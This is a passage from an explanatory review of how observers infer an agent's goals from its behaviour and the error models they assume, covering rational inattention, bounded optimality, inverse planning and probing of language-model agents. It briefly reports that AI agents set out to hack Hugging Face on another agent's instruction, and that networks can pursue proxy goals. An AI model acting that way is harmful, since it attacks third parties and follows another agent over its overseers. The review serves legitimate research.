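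If these errors were random slips, they would be spread across the wrong directions, and asking again would often correct them. Models also repeat exact errors when there are far more possible answers. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs both failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

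### Wording and format

A third difficulty is that rewording or reformatting a question can change a language model's answer even when the task stays the same. Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed this in 2023 by varying only features such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between parts of a prompt. The accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. That was an extreme result from a small, old model, so it is not a good estimate for current ones.

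In the more recent eye-chart study, adding to the instructions a rule for working out a symbol's direction improved Grok's accuracy, but Claude and Gemini did worse with it. An observer therefore could not correct for the rule by assuming that clearer instructions raise beta.

Human framing effects can also be very large. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When the same option was described as letting 400 die, only 22 per cent did, a drop of 50 percentage points. In Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday problems, replacing coffee with stew lowered people's accuracy by almost 80 points.

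The size of the effect therefore doesn't distinguish networks from people, but the kind of change that produces it may. Prospect theory explains the disease result by assuming that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that the wording moves this point. The theory doesn't cover the effect of a colon or an extra space. Stew and coffee differ in what people usually do with them, which could affect how a reader imagines the scene.

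Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine language models on survey questions. They made wording changes that are known to alter people's answers, such as replacing "allow" with "forbid", and changes that should not matter, such as typos. The models generally failed to reproduce the human pattern. Even models that shifted in the human direction on some questions also reacted to changes that had no significant effect on people. Because the study includes a human comparison, it is stronger evidence than a large formatting effect alone.

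An observer could handle such effects by averaging over many phrasings of the same task, but he usually can't choose the phrasing when he studies a record of past behaviour. If every prompt in the record has the same format, he may mistake an effect of the format for a preference.

### Whether people and vision models fail on the same images

Image recognition offers the most direct test of whether networks make human mistakes, because researchers can show the same pictures to both. They compare the results with a measure called error consistency, written κ:

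$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, p_obs, is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement, p_exp, is the share on which they would agree by chance, given their accuracies. If both are right 80 per cent of the time, they would agree by chance on 68 per cent of images (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84 per cent, κ is 0.5. κ is 1 when they fail on exactly the same images and 0 when their errors overlap only as much as chance would produce.

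Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, applied the measure to images with strange distortions, such as photographs rebuilt from tiles of other photographs or covered with small stickers. They chose distortions that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data, and collected 11,400 answers from 19 people. The paper reports κ between people and models as 0.15 to 0.45 in one place and 0 to 0.4 in another.

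The best model was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.2 per cent for the best person and 47.0 per cent for the average person. Some models did well even when stickers hid about 90 per cent of the object, probably because they used what remained of the background. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have overtaken people by using different strategies.

Comparing κ with its maximum of 1 is misleading here for two reasons. First, κ cannot reach 1 when the two accuracies differ. With accuracies of 67.5 and 47.0 per cent on the same images, it could not exceed about 0.60, even if the model failed only on images that people also failed on. Second, people disagree with one another, and each image in this experiment was shown to only one person, so the data cannot show how consistent people would have been among themselves.

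*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment that did allow this comparison, with 52 models and 17 kinds of image corruption. It randomly resampled the data many times to see how much κ varied. People were still more consistent with one another than models were with people, and Klein and colleagues call this gap "probably real". But the ranking of the models was unreliable, since each model's confidence interval overlapped its neighbour's. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten except the leader could have been second.

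The measure is noisy because it depends on individual images. In their simulations, even 400 images left an interval about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines. They recommend using at least 1,000 images that observers classify correctly about 75 per cent of the time. They also show that, for two equally accurate observers, a κ of 0.3 would result if one copied 30 per cent of the other's answers and responded independently on the rest.

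Newer models complicate the critics' case. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had also tried to identify. Error consistency (κ) between two people averaged 0.489, with individual pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, and 30 of these fell below that average. The other four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded it. With only 80 images and 45 models, some of those high scores could be luck, but the result weakens any claim that a network's errors must become less human as it improves.

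A model that resembles people on one visual task may not resemble them on another. When Athreya and Malladi ranked the models by their agreement with people on four tasks, including picking the odd colour out of three, the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. *CHART-6*, also titled *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025), is an earlier comparison on six tests of reading charts. Every model's pattern of errors matched the human pattern far less closely than two halves of the human data matched each other. By contrast, in *AppCon-Bench* (2026), which tests judgments about the appearance of materials, larger models generally agreed with people more than smaller ones did.

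Even a high κ would give an observer only part of the error model needed to infer an agent's goal from its actions. The measure records whether each answer was right, but not which wrong answer was given. If a person mistakes a picture of a cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a lorry, they count as agreeing. The observer also has to know which wrong action the agent would take.

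## The case for keeping bounded rationality but changing the bounds

Language models have limits, though these differ from human ones such as fatigue. Supporters of a middle view accept that networks make errors people don't make, but argue that this is evidence only against the human limits assumed in existing models of bounded rationality. On their view, errors result when an agent pursues a goal as well as its limits allow. An observer can therefore explain a network's errors in the same way, replacing human memory limits and time pressure with whatever constrains the network.

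Cognitive scientists call this approach computational rationality. They start from a limit, work out the best behaviour available to an agent with that limit, and treat the result as a prediction. A list of biases, by contrast, records errors that experimenters have already found.

Zhu and colleagues, for example, used a simulated maze to estimate memory decay. An agent has to look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching object elsewhere. At each step, it has a fixed probability of forgetting what it saw. An agent with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the right place. When the chance of forgetting was 40 per cent, the agent learned to look for longer, and at 70 per cent it learned to go back and check. When it was certain to forget, it guessed without looking. Varying this one parameter produced all three behaviours, which could pass for three different biases.

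Computer scientists have a related idea called bounded optimality. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines an agent as bounded-optimal if its program is the best one its machine can run, even if that program doesn't always choose the best action. A chess program that finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long is useless, and a cruder program that answers in time may be the best one the machine can run.

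### Paying for information

Limited attention is the most fully worked-out limit. Sims's *Implications of rational inattention* (2003) assumes that people's observations can affect their actions only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telephone line that carries only so many bits a second. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) notes that the theory adds only one parameter, either the channel's capacity or a penalty per unit of information.

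Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied the idea to someone choosing from a fixed set of options. He has some prior beliefs about their values, decides what to find out, pays for it, and picks the option that then looks best. The price is c times the expected fall in his uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy, so the price is roughly proportional to the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions he would need to ask. They proved that his best strategy gives these choice probabilities:

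$$P(i \mid v) = \frac{p_i \exp(v_i/c)}{\sum_j p_j \exp(v_j/c)}$$

Here v_i is the true value of option i, and p_i is how often he picks it on average across the situations he thinks he might face. If the options look alike beforehand, the p terms are equal and the formula becomes the softmax, with 1/c as beta. The noise in the Boltzmann model then arises because learning the true values takes more effort than it is worth.

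If the options don't look alike, the predictions can be very different. Suppose option A is better by 1 in 80 per cent of situations, option B is better by 1 in the rest, and c is 0.5. The person picks A 98 per cent of the time when A is better, but picks B only 47 per cent of the time when B is better. The Boltzmann model with beta = 2 gives 88 per cent in both cases. If the stakes double, the person picks B 93 per cent of the time when B is better. If A is better in 90 per cent of situations at the original stakes, the person never checks and always picks A.

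Rational inattention can therefore explain why someone is nearly always wrong about one kind of case, and it might account for people's answers about the stew left on the table. Someone who turns on a stove is usually heating the food, so a reader may not bother to check where the stew is. If so, larger rewards for right answers should make people check.

The theory also deals with Luce's problem of duplicate options. A traveller who knows that the red bus and the blue bus always take the same time ignores one of them. Unlike in any random utility model, a new option can make an old one more popular, because it may give the traveller a reason to investigate, and he may then discover that the old one is good.

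### What limits a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, which have a component called attention that has little to do with what economists mean by the word. For each token, the network scores the earlier tokens for relevance, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. In the standard design, a token that gets almost no weight takes as much computing as one that gets a lot, so nothing here corresponds to c.

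A transformer can still miss relevant information in its context. Its attention weights add up to one, so every irrelevant token slightly reduces the weight left for the relevant ones. If one token scores 5 points above all the others, it gets 60 per cent of the weight among 100 tokens but only 1.5 per cent among 10,000. Real networks have many attention heads and can learn to separate the scores more sharply, so the effect may be smaller.

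Experiments have found losses of this kind. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. Models did best when that document came first or last. With 20 or 30 documents and the right one in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than with no documents. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues made the task harder by avoiding shared words between the question and the relevant sentence. For example, identifying which character had been to Dresden required the fact that the Semper Opera House is there. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99 per cent on short texts to 70 per cent on texts of 32,000 tokens. Newer models may do much better, but these results show that information can be in the input and still not affect the answer.

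People also remember the beginning and end of a list best, but they have to recall a list they can no longer see, while the network still has the whole text. The similarity is therefore weak grounds for reusing a model of human memory. To get human-like memory errors from a language model, researchers have had to build in a limit. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) restricted how much a model could retrieve from earlier in a sentence, which forced it to learn which words were most worth retrieving. The resulting model captured interference, in which readers confuse the word they need with similar ones.

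Researchers have several other candidates for a network's limits. One is computation per token, since a standard transformer puts each token through the same number of layers however hard the question is. A model can get around this by writing out its reasoning, so the permitted length of reasoning is another limit. A third is context length, the maximum amount of text the network can take in. A fourth is the coverage of the training data, which mattered for the networks that read bar charts.

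A model that must answer at once resembles Sims's channel of fixed capacity, because it cannot do more work when a question is harder or more important. A model that can write more reasoning is closer to the agent in Matějka and McKay's version, who chooses how much information is worth acquiring. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, tested whether such models use their effort sensibly. Each of their 3,000 problems listed between 3 and 16 variables and the results of several trials. The task was to find the two variables that determined the outcome under a known logical rule. A solver can test pairs one at a time, which needs little memory, or go through the trials and cross out every pair that each trial rules out, which requires keeping track of many pairs at once.

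The DeepSeek and Qwen models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and moved toward elimination as the number grew. They also wrote more when there were more variables or trials. The models trained specifically to reason stayed almost perfectly accurate, while the others got worse on the hardest rules. Hu and colleagues conclude that sensible use of limited resources can emerge without any reward for saving computation. However, the number of possible pairs and trials accounted for only about 16 per cent of the variation in strategy, by a rough statistical measure. A language model classified the strategies, and it agreed with human labels 86 per cent of the time.

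### Inferring a planning budget

To attribute goals, an observer needs to estimate the limit and the goal together. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) develops a way to do this, using the example of an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes for the blue star when the orange one is hard to find. An observer who allows for limited search can explain this switch, but a Boltzmann observer can't if both paths are as long as before, because the true values haven't changed.

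Their method assumes that the agent runs a planning procedure for a limited number of steps and then acts on the best plan it has found:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b P(b)\, P(a \mid s, R, b)$$

Here s is the situation, R is the reward function and b is the budget, the number of planning steps. The observer looks for the rewards and the distribution of budgets that make the recorded actions most probable. This is practical when each planning step builds on the last, because one long run also produces the result for every smaller budget.

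Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The method predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. It recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, and they suspect that the remaining errors came from the inferred rewards. Errors in the rewards matter here because someone trying to infer an agent's goals wants to know its rewards. The test also favoured the method, because the simulated agents planned exactly as it assumed.

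They then tested the budget model on records of people playing games. In 948 games in which a speaker described a colour for a listener to pick out, it identified the target colour about as often as the Boltzmann model did. It was 0.1 points better when they grouped players by skill and 0.8 points worse when they grouped games by difficulty. In chess, it predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.8 per cent for a rival that also used search. The inferred budgets made sense, because they rose with the players' ratings and with the time allowed. But the researchers assumed that the chess players wanted to win, and none of the tests used a language model as the agent.

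A planning budget also can't explain every failure of a network that plans. An observer who could adjust only the budget would infer that KataGo searched very little in the games it lost to ring traps and a great deal in the others.

### Failure rate and goal depth

It is also possible to describe an agent's limits without saying how it plans. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a bounded agent by two numbers, a failure rate δ and a goal depth n. For every goal that consists of at most n subgoals in sequence, the agent must satisfy

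$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\, \max P(\text{success})$$

where the maximum is over all possible agents. Suppose a robot has to repair a machine or else fetch an engineer, and the best possible robot would succeed 90 per cent of the time. With δ = 0.2, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The definition doesn't require consistent preferences or any of the other axioms of rational choice.

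Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can see how such an agent would act under each goal can work out what the agent has learned about its environment. The method is to offer goals that the agent can meet in either of two incompatible ways and see which it chooses, since the choice shows which way is more likely to work. If an action really has probability P of leading to some state, the estimate is off by at most

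$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.25 for an agent that can handle 11 subgoals and at most about 0.08 for one that can handle 101. The paper also proves that no such estimate is possible for agents that pursue only immediate results. The proofs assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully, and that it always acts the same way given the same history and goal.

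Inverse planning uses knowledge of the environment to infer an agent's goal, whereas this result uses known goals to infer the agent's model of the environment. An observer might therefore set the goals on some tasks, learn what the agent believes, and allow for those beliefs later when the goal is unknown. That would help with errors like KataGo's.

The definition is incomplete as an error model, though, because it limits how often an agent fails but not how. An agent that fails at random and one that always fails in the same place can have the same δ and n. The definition also describes uneven competence poorly. If an agent always fails at one easy goal, δ is 1 for any set of goals that includes it, however good the agent is at the rest.

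### Retrieval in place of calculation

A network may sometimes avoid the limit that causes a person's error. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) makes this argument about games. People have to work out what to do in a game, and they stop well short of the full calculation. A language model can reproduce the solution to a well-known game without calculating it, because textbooks and exam answers contain the solution. Teo describes a person's choice as the textbook answer plus a correction caused by limited computation, and a language model's choice in a well-known game as the textbook answer alone. In an unfamiliar game the model has to calculate, and it should then make its own kinds of errors.

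This fits the game of guessing two thirds of the average, in which language models tend to choose numbers closer to zero than people do. It doesn't fit all the earlier studies that Teo collected. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the textbook answer for a single round is to defect. Brookins and DeBacker found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people, so the model was further from the textbook answer even though it is one of the best-known solutions in game theory. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and another study found that models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical answer in a bargaining game.

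Teo ran no new experiments but proposed ways to tell human errors from those of reasoning models. Human deviations should depend on whether the opponent is a particular person, lean in the direction that loss aversion predicts, and carry over from one round to the next. They should also stay the same when the problem is reworded. A reasoning model's deviations should depend on how much computation it can use, and should change abruptly when the input reaches the context limit. The rewording test looks doubtful, because people's choices can depend heavily on wording, as they did in the disease problem.

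If Teo is right about retrieval, supporters of the middle view can keep their framework, but they have to treat the coverage of the training data as the main limit in familiar games. For unfamiliar games, Teo recommends searching public training data beforehand to confirm the game isn't there. Otherwise, anyone could explain away an awkward result by supposing the model had seen the game.

### When any failure can count as a limit

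The same worry applies to the middle view as a whole. Someone can attribute a blunder in Go to limited search, a false birthday to limited data, and a reaction to an extra space to some limit nobody has identified. If any failure can be explained by positing a limit after the fact, no error could refute the claim that errors come from limits, and the claim doesn't help predict the next error.

Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, proved a version of this for limited attention. If a modeller can choose how to calculate information costs, then for given prior beliefs, rational inattention can produce the same choice probabilities as any random utility model that adds noise to each option's value. Matějka and McKay's formula makes definite predictions because they chose to calculate information costs from entropy.

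The study by Hu and colleagues has a similar weakness. Under its exclusive-or rule, the outcome is positive when exactly one of the two variables is on. The Qwen models rarely used elimination on these problems, even when there were many variables. Hu and colleagues argue that this was also sensible, because each trial rules out too few pairs to be worth the effort. But if variables are on or off at random, an exclusive-or trial eliminates half of the wrong pairs on average, while a trial under an "and" rule eliminates at most three eighths. Elimination could still take more work with exclusive-or, because a positive result under "and" lets the solver cross out every variable that was off. Without a measure of that work, both switching strategy and failing to switch count as evidence of rationality.

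*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) notes that models of bounded rationality generally assume some limitation and derive behaviour such as inattention from it. Economists often have to make such an assumption, but researchers studying a neural network can investigate its limits by counting its reasoning tokens, varying the length of its input and, if they have the training data, checking what the data covers.

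For this approach to be testable, researchers must settle four things before they look at the errors. They must know the goal, which in practice means setting it themselves. They must name the limit and measure it in units that don't depend on the errors it is supposed to explain. They must specify how the limit affects behaviour, as Zhu and colleagues did when they fixed the form of memory decay and estimated only its rate. Finally, they must predict which errors will shrink when the limit is relaxed, and by how much.

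The Go experiments come close to such a test. If too little search caused KataGo's losses, much more search should have ended them, but it didn't. Anyone who instead attributes the losses to gaps in the training games would have to predict, from those games alone, which positions KataGo will misjudge.

Even a well-measured limit predicts errors only if the network performs about as well as that limit allows, which training doesn't guarantee. Further training largely removed KataGo's weakness to the original ring attack, so the weakness was not inevitable in Go programs of this kind. Someone who assumed that KataGo made the best use of its search would not have predicted it.

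## The case that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

Observers describe KataGo's losses to ring traps as blunders because they know its developers trained it to win. Sceptics argue that nobody could infer that goal from its moves, however many games they watched, without assuming something about how it errs.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this view in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about people, but their argument covers any agent. An agent's policy, π, specifies what it does in every situation. They explain a policy with a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes, so it is an error model in the most general sense. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π.

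Suppose a network faces two buttons and always presses the left one. A rational planner, a perversely anti-rational one and an indifferent one can all explain this:

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | How the planner chooses | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Left |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Left |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Presses left whatever the rewards | Left |

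All three pairs predict the network's behaviour perfectly, but someone who wanted to satisfy its preferences would keep the left button under the first pair and remove it under the second. Under the third, nothing they did would make a difference.

For any policy, there is an indifferent planner that ignores its reward and returns that policy, so every reward function fits every agent. More observation cannot help, because this is true even if the observer knows the whole policy. The problem is therefore worse than the ambiguity Ng and Russell found, which an observer can reduce by watching an optimal agent in many environments. Anyone acting on the agent's behalf also risks doing badly, because whatever they do, there is a reward function that fits the agent and under which they fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

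### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Running a planner on a reward function gives the policy, so a program for any fitting pair becomes a program for the policy with a few extra lines:

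$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c$$

No pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy can therefore be much simpler than the policy, but some useless pairs are hardly more complex. In one of them, the reward function gives 1 for whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Building this pair from the policy also takes only a few lines of code, so it is close to the simplest explanation available. It implies that the agent wanted everything it did and never made a mistake.

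The intended explanation of a person's behaviour has to identify each mistake and its size. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. To recover their preferences, an observer would have to know how much of each price was due to this bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this extra detail makes the intended explanation longer than the useless ones.

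The conjecture is less convincing for an agent that someone built from a planner and a goal. The shortest description of a chess program may well be its search procedure together with its way of scoring positions. If so, the intended pair of planner and goal is about as short as any. Even then, it is only a few lines shorter than the useless pairs, and a different programming language could reverse the order.

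The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner and a reward function fit the agent, so does the pair with both signs reversed, and reversing them adds almost nothing to the program's length. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish an agent that pursues a goal well from one that wants the opposite and acts against its own goal. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem, since a planner that ignores its reward runs as fast as the policy.

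### What an observer can add

To separate goals from errors, an observer needs not only behaviour but also assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People often agree about what someone wanted and where he went wrong, which suggests that they share many of them.

Whether an observer needs to separate goals from errors depends on his purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals when this helps to predict what it will do, an approach he called the intentional stance. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes this approach as increasingly useful for AI agents. If an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes using the stance for prediction from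 attributing preferences to a system in order to satisfy them. An observer who knows the button-pressing network's whole policy can predict its behaviour equally well with any of the three explanations, but he needs the right one to know how to help it.

Knowing how an agent works can provide some of the information that behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls with a full house in poker although her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, someone could read the code to see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, but only if they knew what the symbols in the code stood for, and a neural network's weights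 come without labels.

Developers also know what score they trained a network to increase, but a network can learn to pursue something else that scored well in training. An agent's goal doesn't always come from its operator, either. *Math for AI safety* notes that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents set out to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the goal came from another AI agent.

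An observer can also learn the planner from tasks where he knows the goal. Suppose he knows that the button-pressing network's goal in another task is to press the right-hand button, and it does so. He can then rule out the planner that minimises reward and the one that always presses left. This works only if the network plans the same way in both tasks.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this method on simulated agents moving around grids. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of them also chose their moves with Boltzmann noise. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards to model how each agent planned, then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. They measured what percentage of the maximum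 true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

The average score was 89.5 per cent. It fell to 79.7 per cent when the network had learned to imitate a Boltzmann-rational agent instead of the real one, and to 67.0 per cent when it had learned to imitate an optimal agent. But a neural network only approximates planning. For an optimal agent, it scored 86.9 per cent, while an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1 per cent.

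Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results favour learning more than this conclusion suggests. Across all 12 agents, the exact algorithm averaged only 71.9 per cent, because it scored 8.7 per cent on two of the noisy ones. It is the better choice only if the observer already has a good idea of how the agent errs.

They also tried inferring the planner and the rewards together, with no known rewards. This worked nearly as well if the network began as an imitation of an optimal planner, but otherwise scored close to zero. The assumption that the agent was nearly optimal made the difference, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest. The agents were simple simulations, so the results don't show how well either method would work on people or language models.

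If an observer knows how an agent errs, the errors can make the agent's goal easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two possible rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An overoptimistic agent heads for the larger reward, so an observer can tell which one that is.

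### Whether networks are easier to read than people

Developers can copy a network, rerun it on the same input and test it in thousands of situations, but this only reveals more of its policy. The sceptical argument applies even when the whole policy is known. Setting the network's goal and inspecting its internal states are more useful because they provide information that the policy doesn't contain. A developer can tell a language model to pursue a different goal in each of thousands of tasks, whereas a psychologist usually has to pay people and assume that they want the money.

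The network still has to adopt the goal it is given. A language model whose answers change with the format of a question may also err differently from one task to the next.

Observers also have less idea what to assume about a network than about a person. Observers who see a man burn his hand on a stove conclude that it was an accident, because they know that people dislike pain. They have no comparable knowledge of networks' goals. Their sense of which mistakes are plausible may mislead them too. When a person solves hard problems and then fails an easy one of the same kind, observers may reasonably suspect that he wasn't trying. With a network, the same pattern may only reflect uneven competence.

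### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Armstrong and Mindermann allow the agent to be irrational in any way. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make much more favourable assumptions. The observer knows what outcome the agent wants, and the agent always makes the best decision according to its world model, which represents cause and effect. They describe this model with equations that determine each variable from other variables and hidden factors. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched the agent.

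Even so, the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new setting. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Among its original patients, 60 per cent do well on treatment 1 and 40 per cent on treatment 0. Doctors consider using the system for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40 per cent of the original patients had.

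Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that make identical predictions about the original patients. Under the first, 80 per cent of the new patients would do well on treatment 1 and 20 per cent on treatment 0. Under the second, the figures would be 40 and 80 per cent. A system with the first model would choose treatment 1 and a system with the second would choose treatment 0, but a system's past behaviour does not show which model it has.

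The data do limit what the system can believe. Among the 40 per cent of original patients who already had the relevant blood pressure, treatment 1 works for all and treatment 0 for half. This gives treatment 1 an advantage of 20 percentage points across the whole group. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond at that blood pressure, and their responses could change the advantage by up to 60 points in either direction. The system must therefore believe that the advantage is between −40 and 80 points. Because this range includes zero, the observer cannot rule out either choice.

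For an outcome that is either good (Y = 1) or bad (Y = 0), and with no other information about the case, an observer can rule out a decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

$$P_d(z, Y=1) + P_{d^*}(z, Y=0) > 1$$

z is the condition that will hold in the new environment. The first term is the share of observed cases under decision d in which z held and the outcome was good. The second is the share under d* in which z held and the outcome was bad. If the decisions don't affect z, the sum can exceed 1 only if z held in more than half of the observed cases. So behaviour is a poor guide to what an agent will do in conditions that used to be rare.

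If the observer knows that something about the environment will change but has no idea how, he cannot rule out any decision. The bounds also widen if the agent pursues a proxy for the outcome he observes. Suppose the medical system's own measure of health is good in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the real one is good. The range for treatment 1's advantage grows to between −64 and 82 points. If the observer assumes no link between the two measures, he cannot use behaviour to limit what the system might prefer. If the agent is boundedly rational and notices only large differences in value, the observer needs stronger evidence to rule anything out.

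Observing the agent in more environments can narrow the bounds, so this is one way copying and rerunning a network does help. Richens and colleagues could recover an agent's beliefs from its choices partly because they assumed the agent observed everything relevant. In the medical example, hidden factors affect both blood pressure and the outcome, so the same data fit different beliefs about causes.

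### Whether a goal depends on who is looking

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, question whether there are goals to measure. They criticise a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues. Under this measure, the better we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it optimises for a goal, the more the agent is directed toward that goal. The standard example is a mouse in a maze that contains cheese.

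If the cheese is missing, a mouse searching for it may move just like one wandering about. Methods that combine behaviour with measured capability may resolve some such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the goal itself has no definite description. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and all these descriptions fit the same run. Behaviour is even harder to interpret when other agents are present. A mouse that moves away from the cheese while a rival watches may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To decide, the observer needs a model of what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculations quickly become impractical.

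They don't think looking inside the agent solves the problem. Different systems can implement the same goal in different ways, and an agent need not represent its whole goal. A mouse, for example, might find cheese by searching for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that the weights contain no trace of the goal, since running each network on data from both tasks would probably reveal which one it had learned.

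Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness describe how well an observer's model fits a system, not an objective property of the system, though they accept that such measures can still be useful. One reply is that observers can test many of the competing descriptions. An experimenter can replace the cheese with other food, or feed the mouse beforehand, and see whether it still runs. Such tests will never eliminate every alternative, but they only have to eliminate those that matter for the experimenter's purpose.

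Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the best answer in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which compares a model's behaviour with its internal states. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with published weights, move through grids toward a goal square. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions but was less reliable about walls.

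The researchers worked out the best moves on these reconstructed maps. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on a false picture of the grid. Someone who saw only the moves could not have told these from real failures to pursue the goal.

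Some of the matches may be coincidences, because several moves can be equally good in an open grid. The share of matches was lowest, at 37.4 per cent, in the densest mazes, which had no alternative routes. It is also unclear whether the model used the map that the probe recovered. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to move its position or the goal, its choices changed only if they altered all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text.

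In another version of the task, the grid contained a key but no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were toward it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The moves fit a bias in how the model pursues the goal square, but they also fit a second, weaker goal of collecting keys.

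## How far a wrong error model distorts the inferred goal

A wrong error model matters only if it leads an observer to infer the wrong goal. People could therefore use models of human error on neural networks despite a poor fit if goal inference tolerates large mistakes about how agents err, but even a model that fits fairly well might be useless if small mistakes can ruin the inference.

Skalse and Abate made this precise in 2023. An observer assumes that an agent turns its reward function into behaviour in one way, f, when it really does so in another way, g. The agent's true reward function is R*. The observer looks for a reward function R_h that would produce the same behaviour under the assumed model:

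$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The assumed model is robust to the mistake if every such R_h is close enough to the true reward function, R*. Skalse and Abate used two standards of closeness. The strict standard requires R_h to rank all policies in the same order as R*, while the loose one requires only that R_h and R* have the same best policies. More data cannot help an observer whose model is not robust, because the definition already assumes he knows exactly how often the agent takes each action.

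### A wrong beta

Suppose an agent is Boltzmann-rational with parameter β, but the observer assumes β′. The formula for Boltzmann choice gives the agent's odds of choosing action a over action b:

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \beta\,[Q(a)-Q(b)]$$

The observer sees these odds and divides their logarithm by β′ instead of β, so he infers

$$Q_h(a)-Q_h(b) = \frac{\beta}{\beta'}\,[Q(a)-Q(b)]$$

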